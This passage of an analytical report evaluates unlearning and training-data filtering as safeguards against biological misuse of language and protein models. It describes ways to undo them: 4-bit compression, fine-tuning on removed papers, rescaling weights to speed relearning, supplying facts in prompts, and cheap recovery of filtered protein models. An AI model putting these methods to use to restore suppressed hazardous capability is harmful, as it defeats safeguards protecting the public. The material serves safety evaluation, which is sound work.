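A high recovery rate is strong evidence that unlearning only suppressed the facts, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it removed them, since a different attack might have succeeded. The test is also hard to apply to a skill such as diagnosing failed experiments, which doesn't divide into independent facts. The attack is realistic, though, because someone who found some of the removed facts in a library could use them to recover others that they couldn't find.

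### Knowledge that returns when the weights are compressed

Removed knowledge can also return without an attack on the model. Developers and users often compress a model to 4 bits per weight to make it cheaper to run. In May, *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applied six unlearning methods, not including RMU, to Llama-3.1-8B and then compressed the resulting models.

The methods that had substantially lowered the WMDP biology score lost some of their effect. Models regained up to five percentage points of accuracy according to the paper's abstract, or six to seven according to its introduction. The recovery required no hazardous data or further training.

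Compressing a model to four bits can undo unlearning because it rounds each weight to the nearest of only 16 levels. In the model studied, the smallest gap between levels was about 0.00084, while unlearning spread over the whole model typically changed a weight by roughly 0.000001. Most weights therefore round to the level they would have had without unlearning. Other methods survived compression, but mainly because they had hardly changed the model's answers, lowering scores by only 1.6 points on average across a larger set of experiments.

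Sadhu and colleagues propose concentrating the changes in about 3% of the weights and making each change large enough to survive the rounding. In their own test, compression then lowered the WMDP score by a further four points. This is a sensible repair for an accidental failure, but a model that withstands compression may not withstand someone fine-tuning it.

A gain of five to seven points is much smaller than the roughly thirty that Łucki and colleagues recovered, but it would still be enough to push a model that had scored just below a threshold over it. A developer who tested only the uncompressed model would not notice.

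### Making relearning slower

If unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights, a developer might still try to make that knowledge slow and expensive to recover. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many training steps it took to restore WMDP biology scores in versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected by various methods. The attacks ran for up to about 510 steps.

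The result depended heavily on how far each training step moved the weights. With the smallest steps, the score for TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, rose from 29.0% to only 30.7% after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only that step size would have reported near-complete protection. With steps five times larger, TAR's score reached 60.9% after about 126 steps, while RMU's took about 40 steps to rise from 25.9% to 62.5%. TAR therefore slowed the attack by a factor of about three, but 126 steps is still very little training.

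Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical account of such defences. For a well-behaved (smooth and convex) training problem, the best standard method is guaranteed to get within an error ε of its goal after about

k = √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² ÷ ε) − 1 steps

Here θ₀ is the model's weights at release, θ* is the set of weights the attacker wants to reach, and L is the greatest curvature of the loss, which limits how large a step the attacker can safely take. A defender would struggle to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ*, because a pretrained model's weights are already close to those that fine-tuning would reach. The paper's method, SpecDef, therefore increases L. It stretches some of the model's internal calculations and adds layers that undo the stretching, so that the model gives the same answers as before but is harder to train.

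SpecDef slows training by someone who doesn't know about the defence, which could prevent accidental misuse. But Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences, including their own. They conclude that a method meant to withstand determined attackers will have to do something other than slow training.

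*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop a released model from acquiring a forbidden capability, whether or not it ever had it. Fine-tuning changes a model by sending a correction signal, the gradient, back through its units. Many units pass back almost no signal when their input is strongly negative. The method trains a disposable copy of the model on hazardous examples to see which units respond most. In the original model, it then makes the inputs to those units strongly negative whenever the hazardous subject comes up, so that they pass back little gradient during fine-tuning.

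Their definition of success is close to a threshold target. They set a maximum acceptable level of the forbidden capability and require that no attack in a stated class raises the model above it. They exclude attacks that also ruin the model's general abilities, because the model may then merely have memorised the attacker's data. This exclusion is fair when testing what the released model contributes, but someone who wants help with a weapon may not care that the model has become bad at everything else.

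The researchers first ran a pilot on older methods, using facts about invented authors that the model had never seen. When the attacker fine-tuned on 160 facts, a score for how fully the model could reproduce them rose from 0.032 to 0.257 in the RMU model and from 0.112 to 0.326 in the NPO model, so both learned the new material despite low starting scores. When the researchers blocked the correction signal in the 10% of units they had identified as most important, the model learned about 24% less. This supports the idea that those units matter, but about three quarters of the learning took place without them. In the main experiments, gradient sealing resisted fine-tuning better than the older methods on both WMDP and the invented authors, which is promising, though the older methods set a low standard.

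Casper and colleagues, who surveyed the open problems but ran no attacks of their own, argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make the attack sufficiently burdensome. If they are right, a claim that a model resists relearning means little unless it specifies an attack budget, such as a number of examples and training steps. The budgets described above are all far below the seven-figure sum that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend on gpt-oss.

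### When the test is also the target

Unlearning can break the usual link between a proxy task and the real activity, so a score of 30% on WMDP is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless if the model has undergone unlearning. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that testers begin with even odds that a model could help with the real task. Among ordinary models that could help, 5% would fail the proxy task, compared with 90% of models that couldn't. A failure then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 5%:

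0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose that unlearning makes 80% of the capable models fail as well. After the same failure, the probability is

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.47

The testers have learned almost nothing from the low score. The real percentages are unknown, and the figures for ordinary models may not apply here.

The training data in the WMDP experiments was quite close to the test. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of the training, but their biology texts were the papers those questions were based on. Researchers can also fit a method to a benchmark without training on it, by trying many settings and keeping the version with the best scores.

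An unlearned model can score poorly on the proxy and still be dangerous, either because the knowledge is still there in suppressed form or because unlearning removed only what the proxy measures and left other dangerous abilities intact. For RMU, recovery tests point mainly to suppression. The method affected the whole subject and not just a list of questions, since scores on the 122 private questions fell about as much as scores on the public ones, and virology scores on MMLU fell to the level of guessing.

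The easiest remedy is to ask new types of question about the same subject. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts from plain text and tested them with multiple-choice questions, so that a model that had only learned to avoid one format wouldn't be counted as having forgotten the facts. They also cite work on an earlier unlearning method in which changing the question format alone brought some information back. The 122 private questions are less useful here because they had the same authors and format as the rest. A new format still tests the same facts, so it won't reveal a dangerous skill that the benchmark never covered.

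To find such a skill, testers need tasks that played no part in the unlearning, such as diagnosing a failed experiment or planning a long laboratory project. The original model must do well on these tasks, or the unlearned model's failure won't be evidence that unlearning removed the skill. If unlearning lowered a model's WMDP score from 60% to 30% but its troubleshooting score only from 50% to 48% (invented figures again), it would have removed much of the model's ability to answer WMDP questions but left most of the practical help. A filtered model would be a useful second comparison. Developers must not use these tasks to choose between versions of the unlearned model, because the tasks would then become part of the unlearning target.

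Recovery tests check whether unlearning has only suppressed the hazardous knowledge. Testers should fine-tune the unlearned model on unrelated material, on some of the removed facts and on the full hazardous texts, and they should also compress it. The TAR results are a good reason to try several training settings and report the worst outcome. Testers should run the same tests on the original model for comparison. A safety case would then have to use the results to estimate how far the unlearned model remains below the capability threshold.

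The withheld tasks are most informative after these attacks. A multiple-choice score can recover because the model no longer avoids the right answer, though it may still be unable to guide anyone through an experiment. The score can also stay low while the practical skill returns. If the attacked model still does badly on practical tasks that the original handles well, and the attackers had a realistic budget, the developer has fairly good evidence of inability. None of the WMDP unlearning experiments described here provides such evidence.

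## Language models trained without hazardous biology texts

Under retraining equivalence, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model matches one that never saw the hazardous data. Nobody retrains a frontier model just to make that comparison, but researchers have trained smaller language models from scratch on filtered text. These models are the closest available examples of what successful unlearning would produce, and their scores help show whether it would also bring a model below a capability threshold.

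*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first published in August 2025) describes one of the most detailed public experiments, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design and the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

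### A deliberately broad filter

To find those documents, the team used a language model to pick out 6,178 technical terms from the hazardous papers collected for WMDP. A simple text search then flagged every document that contained two or more of these terms.

The strong filter removed every document the search flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents in the main training run (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main run, but in the final stage it removed only the flagged documents that a small classifier scored as hazardous, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

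The search was deliberately crude. On a labelled sample that included web text, it found 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so the filtering must also have removed a lot of ordinary medical research. In the notation of retraining equivalence, the team chose a very broad F.

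That breadth may be one reason the filter worked. Casper and colleagues think that filtering training data can provide a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a niche scientific topic or a tendency such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar view. A developer's threshold may describe a fairly narrow dangerous ability, but filtering the training data to remove that ability could also remove much of the model's knowledge of the surrounding field.

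### What ignorance looks like on WMDP

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| 1,076 questions with the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The team added the second and third tests because WMDP answers are easier to guess than they look. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The strongly filtered model did no better than chance on the third test, which scores each answer separately so that the model can't compare the options.

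In the earlier unlearning results, RMU lowered three models to between 31% and 34% on the full set of biology questions, whereas a model that had seen very little of the material scored about 40%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap suggests that RMU disrupted how the models handled the questions, rather than just removing their knowledge of the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern among their own models. They applied circuit breaking, which works much like RMU, to the unfiltered model, and it lowered the score on multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. This result is a real counterpart to the invented figures used earlier to separate the two standards, in which the unlearned model scored below the retrained one.

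General ability held up well. The average score over MMLU and three tests of language and common sense fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by nearly two points with the weak one. However, the claim that filtering did no damage applies only to subjects outside biology, and biologists might notice gaps left by the missing papers.

### Fine-tuning a model that never learned the material

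The difference between suppressing knowledge and lacking it was clearest when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain little or nothing that would teach a model to answer WMDP questions. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as RMU did after ten unrelated examples. The filtered models' WMDP scores did not change, because these models had no hidden knowledge for the fine-tuning to restore.

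The team then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology to try to teach them the missing subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The team estimated that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training could withstand. Earlier defences had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers also tried an attack with 80,000 of the documents that their classifier rated most hazardous. Those documents raised WMDP scores less than the same number of tokens from the papers did, although an attacker who had everything the filter removed might do better.

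These results rank the defences against each other but don't show how far any model was from a threshold, and 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run a few thousand more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of one full attack on these models at about $50. A million dollars, the low end of the budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker, would pay for 20,000 such attacks. A larger model would cost more to attack, but the cost would have to rise enormously to stop that attacker.

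The team responds that data may be the real obstacle, because WMDP was expensive to build and a set of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. This is plausible, but WMDP's $200,000 cost is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because it also covered expert-written test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. The team says nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting dangerous data relates to the success of fine-tuning on it.

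The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false biology, using another language model to rewrite the hazardous papers so that the advanced details were wrong. Models trained on these papers learned the real material slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but overall they were no better protected than models with filtering alone. The false papers often increased the models' scores, and the researchers suspect that biology-like text helped them guess.

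### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To measure this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 hazardous papers. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from making good use of the abstract. Fine-tuning removed that protection too, and no tested combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with access to the abstract.

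A model's low score from memory is weak evidence of how well it would do with web search on questions whose answers are online. Search is a form of elicitation, so it counts towards the maximum in the threshold formula. A company that runs the model on its own servers can screen the search results or block some topics, but someone who has downloaded the weights can connect any search tool. Web browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in OpenAI's worst-case biology test.

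However, this was a fairly easy test of reading. The abstract always contained the answer, and the team had asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial. A real search also requires knowing what to look for, telling good sources from bad ones and combining details from several papers. A model with no background in virology might be noticeably worse at that, but the experiment didn't measure it. Searching also can't turn up practical know-how that nobody has written down.

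Search could therefore restore nearly all of a filtered model's exam score, but the model might still provide less uplift than an unfiltered one because the unfiltered model might be better at explaining what it finds. Measuring the difference would require a trial with people.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a smaller result in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document.

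Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, on artificial test documents. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and 1 is perfect. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole training set. When the researchers added Claude as a second check on the small model's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised the hazardous score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter can therefore score well in testing and still fail to lower the hazardous score, which the developer learns only after training the model.

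They chose the small classifier alone and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. At the selected setting, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it measures from the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores for general knowledge, harmless science, code and prose did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores rose at some levels of filter strictness and fell at others.

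The experiment is decent evidence that a developer can filter out hazardous text without obvious harm to a model's other abilities. It is weak evidence about capability thresholds, because the unfiltered model answered barely a third of the questions correctly and was hardly dangerous. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. They left fine-tuning and prompting for later work, so it is unknown how easily these methods could have recovered the 2.9 points.

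### Why an ignorant model may still learn quickly

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the idea that lacking information makes a model hard to retrain. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that the information a model contains and how fast it learns are separate properties. Rosati also led the earlier work on SpecDef, which slows training by changing a model's internal calculations.

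Their argument starts with perfect filtering. If the hazardous documents never entered training, the mutual information between the weights and that particular collection of documents is zero. A developer might hope that this guarantees slow relearning.

Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by a × b gives the same output when a and b are both 1 as when a is 10 and b is 0.1, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by asking them questions. But training changes a and b separately, and one small step changes their product by an amount proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 in the first version and about 100 in the second, so with the same step size the second starts learning about fifty times as fast.

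The information is the same for both versions, so a guarantee based on information alone has to hold for the faster one. An attacker with the weights can also rearrange them before starting. Language models decide which earlier tokens matter by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. An easy way to rearrange the weights is to multiply the query weights by some number α and divide the key weights by α, which leaves the products and every answer the same.

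Rosati and colleagues then give an example in which the guarantee fails completely. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X, and the model outputs a × X. At first a is 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The training loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. Yet before that step, the model would satisfy the strict definition of removal that Deeb and Roger proposed for unlearning.

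The attacker in this example still has to supply correct answers to train on. Removing information from the weights therefore forces the attacker to get those facts elsewhere, but it doesn't ensure that teaching them to the model takes long.

### A test on the same models

The group tested the argument on the unfiltered and strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned each on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, held out 100 questions, and repeated every run three times.

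| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on questions kept aside | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. Rosati and colleagues say in their introduction that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were arranged, but they later limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

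The more cautious claim is much easier to defend because the new attack ran for 293 steps, while the original ran for up to 10,000, and it trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers. A model that trains on WMDP questions can learn patterns in the test, such as correct answers tending to be long, as well as biology. On the held-out questions, which measure knowledge better, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With only 100 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the result is inconclusive.

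The comparison is also uneven, because the group sped up the filtered model but reported no run in which they sped up the unfiltered one. A sensible attacker would choose the best arrangement of weights for each. The group also didn't show that filtering had left the filtered model with an unusually slow arrangement. Their results prove that rearranging the weights can produce a gap of this size, but not that it produced the original gap.

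The criticism doesn't undermine the Wikipedia result either. That result concerned whether training on harmless text would bring back hidden knowledge, and an arrangement that speeds up learning can't supply facts that are in neither the weights nor the training text.

Still, the main lesson for testers seems right: a count of recovery steps means little unless they have looked for the fastest attack. The original experiment used a single learning rate. In a small test on an unlearned BERT-Tiny model, rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. That was a single run, but an attacker could use the same method against any unlearned model with public weights.

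O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Other researchers still treat filtering as the method to outperform. *DETER* (2026), a November paper on making models harder to fine-tune, uses filtering as its main comparison and adjusts the attacker's learning rate before measuring resistance. This addresses one weakness of the original attack, but a tester would also have to try rescaling.

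### Comparing a filtered model with a threshold

None of these experiments shows that filtering can bring a model below a capability threshold, because the unfiltered models were almost certainly below every developer's biological weapons threshold already. They were weak even for small models. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered 52.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open-weight model of similar size.

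A developer would therefore have to filter the data for a model that would otherwise cross the threshold. Nobody knows how well filtering would work at that scale. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing the unwanted ability. But frontier models are far larger, and they warn that larger models might learn a subject from the few samples that the filter misses, or from text in the prompt. A filter that finds 98% of hazardous documents may therefore be good enough for a small model but not for one that learns a lot from a single paper.

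The tests would have to change too. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern how much a model helps people with little training, which multiple-choice tests can't measure. The filtered model would need to attempt troubleshooting questions and long laboratory plans, with experts judging the results. If it did badly, a trial could compare novices who had the model with novices who had only the internet. In every test, the model should have web search and any papers a real user could obtain, since its ignorance may not matter once it has them.

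If a model's weights are public, testers should also train it on the documents the filter removed. They should try several learning rates and rescaled versions of the weights, with the same budget as the attacker in the threat model. The number of training steps needed to teach the model a dangerous capability matters only if it exceeds that attacker's budget.

A developer would need an unfiltered model for comparison to tell whether filtering caused a low score. The computing contract for all the *Deep Ignorance* training runs came to $476,000. A frontier model costs far more, so a developer would probably have to compare pairs of smaller models and extrapolate.

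Some companies may already have relevant evidence from filtering their own training data. O'Brien and colleagues list several frontier developers that mention filtering out harmful content, but say that none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and had the original idea for the study, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about it. The list includes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the model for which the company could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic may have filtered only a little biology for that model, but whatever it filtered was not enough to support an inability argument.

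## The UK AI Security Institute's study of filtered protein models

Some developers of biological AI models have been more open about what they filter. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. On 26 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of this kind of filtering and found it "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The full account is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere.

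### Why protein models come with filtered data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model is trained on millions of these strings by predicting letters that researchers have hidden, which requires it to learn regularities in how proteins are built. Researchers can then use the model to predict how a mutation would affect a protein, or which parts of the chain touch when it folds. These predictions help people design medicines and enzymes, but predictions about viral proteins might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

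Developers usually release such models with open weights, so they can't rely on screening users' requests, but filtering affects the weights themselves. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), developers of open-weight models widely use filtering to reduce legal and safety risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes it as "capability limitation" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and thinks it is becoming more common for biological tools. It is still rare among them, however: Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind on only 1.4% of notable biological models other than large language models.

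Earlier evidence on whether filtering works was incomplete. Filtering made ESM3-open much worse on viral proteins and left its performance on others about the same, but nobody had measured how much fine-tuning would undo this. Another group improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded viral genomes. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability they had restored.

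### Twenty-three models and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training both kinds of model themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size they trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones, with data drawn from a public collection of nearly 50 million protein sequences.

| Proteins removed from the training data | Share of all sequences |
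|---|---|
| Viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

The researchers trained 23 models in all, because they used only the two broadest filters at the largest size. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens (mostly single amino acids). They trained each one only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes.

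They then tested the models on viral proteins and on other proteins in three ways. In the first test, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured

error = average of −ln p(correct amino acid)

where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. In the second test, the model ranked mutations by how well the protein would still work, and the researchers compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The third test used the model's internal calculations to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

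### What the filters removed

These are the changes in the largest model after the researchers removed all viral proteins:

| Test | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing amino acids | Up 0.173 nats | Changed by less than 0.01 |
| Correlation with measured effects of mutations | Down 0.124 | Changed by less than 0.01 |
| Accuracy in predicting contacts | Down 2.8 percentage points | Up 0.6 points |

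An extra 0.173 nats means the model typically gave the right amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model did. With the broadest filter, the increase was about 0.26 nats, or 23% less probability.

Filtering mainly affected predictions for viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models got better at predicting mutations in both viral and other proteins. The models trained without viral proteins made 99% of that improvement on other proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. Filtering therefore had a larger effect as models grew, as Rathi and Radford had found for language models. It had no clear effect on mutation prediction in models below 650 million parameters.

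When the researchers filtered out only some virus families, the damage was also largely limited to those families. A narrow filter caused much of the damage that a broad one did. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences caused only 1.6 times as much damage. Someone filtering proteins can therefore choose a fairly small set F, whereas the filter that worked on language models was much broader.

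However, the damage from filtering varied widely between viruses, which the average doesn't show. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for roughly three quarters of the damage, apparently because the unfiltered model performed best on that family and so had the most performance to lose. In the 650-million-parameter model, error rose by 0.36 nats for viruses that infect humans but aren't on government control lists, and by only 0.07 for those that are on the lists. Calling the filtering "effective" is therefore much more accurate for viral proteins in general than for the viruses that governments worry about most.

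### Eighty dollars of fine-tuning

To test how durable the filtering's effect was, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had withheld. They ran 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, 0.4% of the number used in each model's original training. They counted a filtered model as recovered when it did at least as well as the unfiltered model of the same size.

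Models of every size recovered within that limit. The table shows results for the broadest filter. The smaller models' costs are converted to dollars at the researchers' rate of $4 an hour for an H100, a high-end AI chip.

| Parameters | Extra error on viral proteins before fine-tuning | Computing cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 nats | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 nats | Under $0.15 |
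| 150 million | 0.09 nats | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 nats | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 nats | $47 to $79 |

The first results column averages over all the viral proteins tested, while the costs are for a group that was slow to recover. Mutation prediction cost even less to recover, roughly $16 to $23 in the largest model.

Recovery was not perfect. On a second set of 45 viral mutation tests, each model scored more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on at most two tests, but the worst shortfall was 0.136. The fine-tuned models also became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Neither problem is likely to deter an attacker.

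Larger models improved more with each fine-tuning step, but they had a larger gap to close, so the total cost still rose with size. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, although a hundredfold increase would still leave it below $8,000. The true cost may be lower than these figures, because the team tried only one kind of attack and suspects that cheaper ones exist. They left out the cost of finding the data, which they consider reasonable because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

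In August 2025, AISI had described filtering as a much stronger defence for language models than defences added after training, but those hardly worked. A full attack on those filtered language models takes about as many resources as one on the largest protein model, so the protein filter isn't obviously less durable in absolute terms.

### The two standards come apart

The filtered protein models satisfy retraining equivalence because they were never trained on the withheld proteins. Fine-tuning them afterwards doesn't change this, because the standard applies only to the model the developer produced.

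More than one choice of F can still satisfy it. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of viruses could reasonably set F to all viral proteins, or to those plus their close relatives from other organisms. Both choices give a perfectly "forgetful" model, but at the largest model size the second did about 50% more damage to the model's predictions about viral proteins.

Under the threshold target, the fine-tuning does count. Someone who can download the weights, get the public data and spend $80 can reach roughly the capability of the unfiltered model. At these sizes, therefore, filtering can't bring an open-weight protein model below a threshold for anyone able to fine-tune it. It could bring the model below a threshold for people who use it through a website that doesn't allow fine-tuning.

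Training on harmless data also helped. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations, then tested it on 18 held-out sets of viral measurements. All these models had the same design and differed only in their training.

| Largest model | Correlation on viral mutations |
|---|---|
| Filtered, before fine-tuning | 0.141 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on non-viral measurements only | 0.214 |
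| Filtered, then fine-tuned on viral and non-viral measurements | 0.236 |
| Unfiltered, before fine-tuning | 0.257 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on the withheld viral sequences | 0.282 |

Fine-tuning on non-viral measurements closed 63% of the gap without teaching the model anything about viruses. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia left the filtered language models' scores on hazardous material unchanged. The protein model learned to predict mutations better in general, and some of that skill carried over to viruses, so the result probably doesn't mean that it had hidden knowledge of them. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. On a separate set of 16 viral tests, less similar to the fine-tuning data, non-viral fine-tuning closed only a third of the gap.

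Suppose a developer had set the limit at a correlation of 0.20 (an invented figure). The filtered model would have passed on release, then failed after a customer fine-tuned it for ordinary protein engineering. That failure would not count against the filter under retraining equivalence, since even an excellent filter can't stop a model from generalising. If the target is the threshold, the failure does count, and the developer should have tested for it.

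### What a threshold could mean for a specialised tool

Most capability thresholds, including Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold in biology, describe help that a general assistant gives to a person. A protein model instead takes a string of letters and returns probabilities, which would mean very little to a novice. Even an extremely capable protein model might therefore stay below a threshold written for novices, although a specialist could find it very useful.

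Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish two threats. In one, a language model provides information and helps with planning. In the other, somebody uses a specialised biological tool to make something new. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is one of the few developers whose frontier safety framework mentions biological design tools. That is a useful start, but to apply a threshold to a protein model, a developer also has to say what the model must be unable to do and how to measure it.

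Mutation prediction seems the best of the study's measurements for a capability threshold because it is closest to a task somebody would want the model to do. A developer could set a maximum correlation on viruses of concern and test the model after fine-tuning, but shouldn't average over all viruses, because one harmless family could dominate the result. Error in nats is useful for comparing filters, but it is hard to see why an error of 2.1 should be acceptable and 2.0 dangerous. Predicting contacts is a more practical skill than the one measured by error in nats, but filtering changed the score by only a few points.

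The cost of recovery could serve as a second threshold. For example, a developer could require that restoring a filtered model's ability cost more than a realistic attacker could spend. This measures tamper resistance fairly directly and would have given a clear answer here. But the threshold would need regular revision as computing gets cheaper, and it wouldn't show whether the restored ability is dangerous.

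These measurements don't show how much harm a model could help cause. Maiwald and colleagues say they measured capability on viral proteins rather than absolute risk, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model. A better ranking of mutations is also far from a working virus, which someone would still have to make and test in a laboratory. An uplift trial could measure more of this, but its participants would have to be specialists, not novices.

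The user may also have help from a general AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could choose a biological tool, operate it and explain the results, which would reduce the expertise a person needs. An agent might eventually also do the fine-tuning. A threshold for the tool alone would not account for this help, so a developer should test the tool together with a capable agent, even if another company made the agent.

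### Controlling access instead

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that access to the models or to the data needed to train them may also need to be controlled. They kept their own models, filtered data and fine-tuning code private.

The study's conclusion rests on one family of models, ESM-2, which is known to be relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. Even the unfiltered model may therefore be well below any sensible capability threshold. The researchers also trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The damage from filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run would probably have made filtering look more effective, and might have made recovery more expensive. Filtering might do less for some newer protein models that look up related sequences while they run, because a user could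 supply the missing proteins without any training.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, proposes controlling access to models by sorting tools by risk and checking that users are legitimate. Thresholds for specialised tools would then have a practical purpose, since a tool's measured capability could determine who may use it. Filtering would also be more useful, because a developer could offer the filtered model widely and reserve fine-tuning for approved users. But controlling access to a model only works if others can't easily build their own. On the day it published the protein study, AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate biological tools from limited information.

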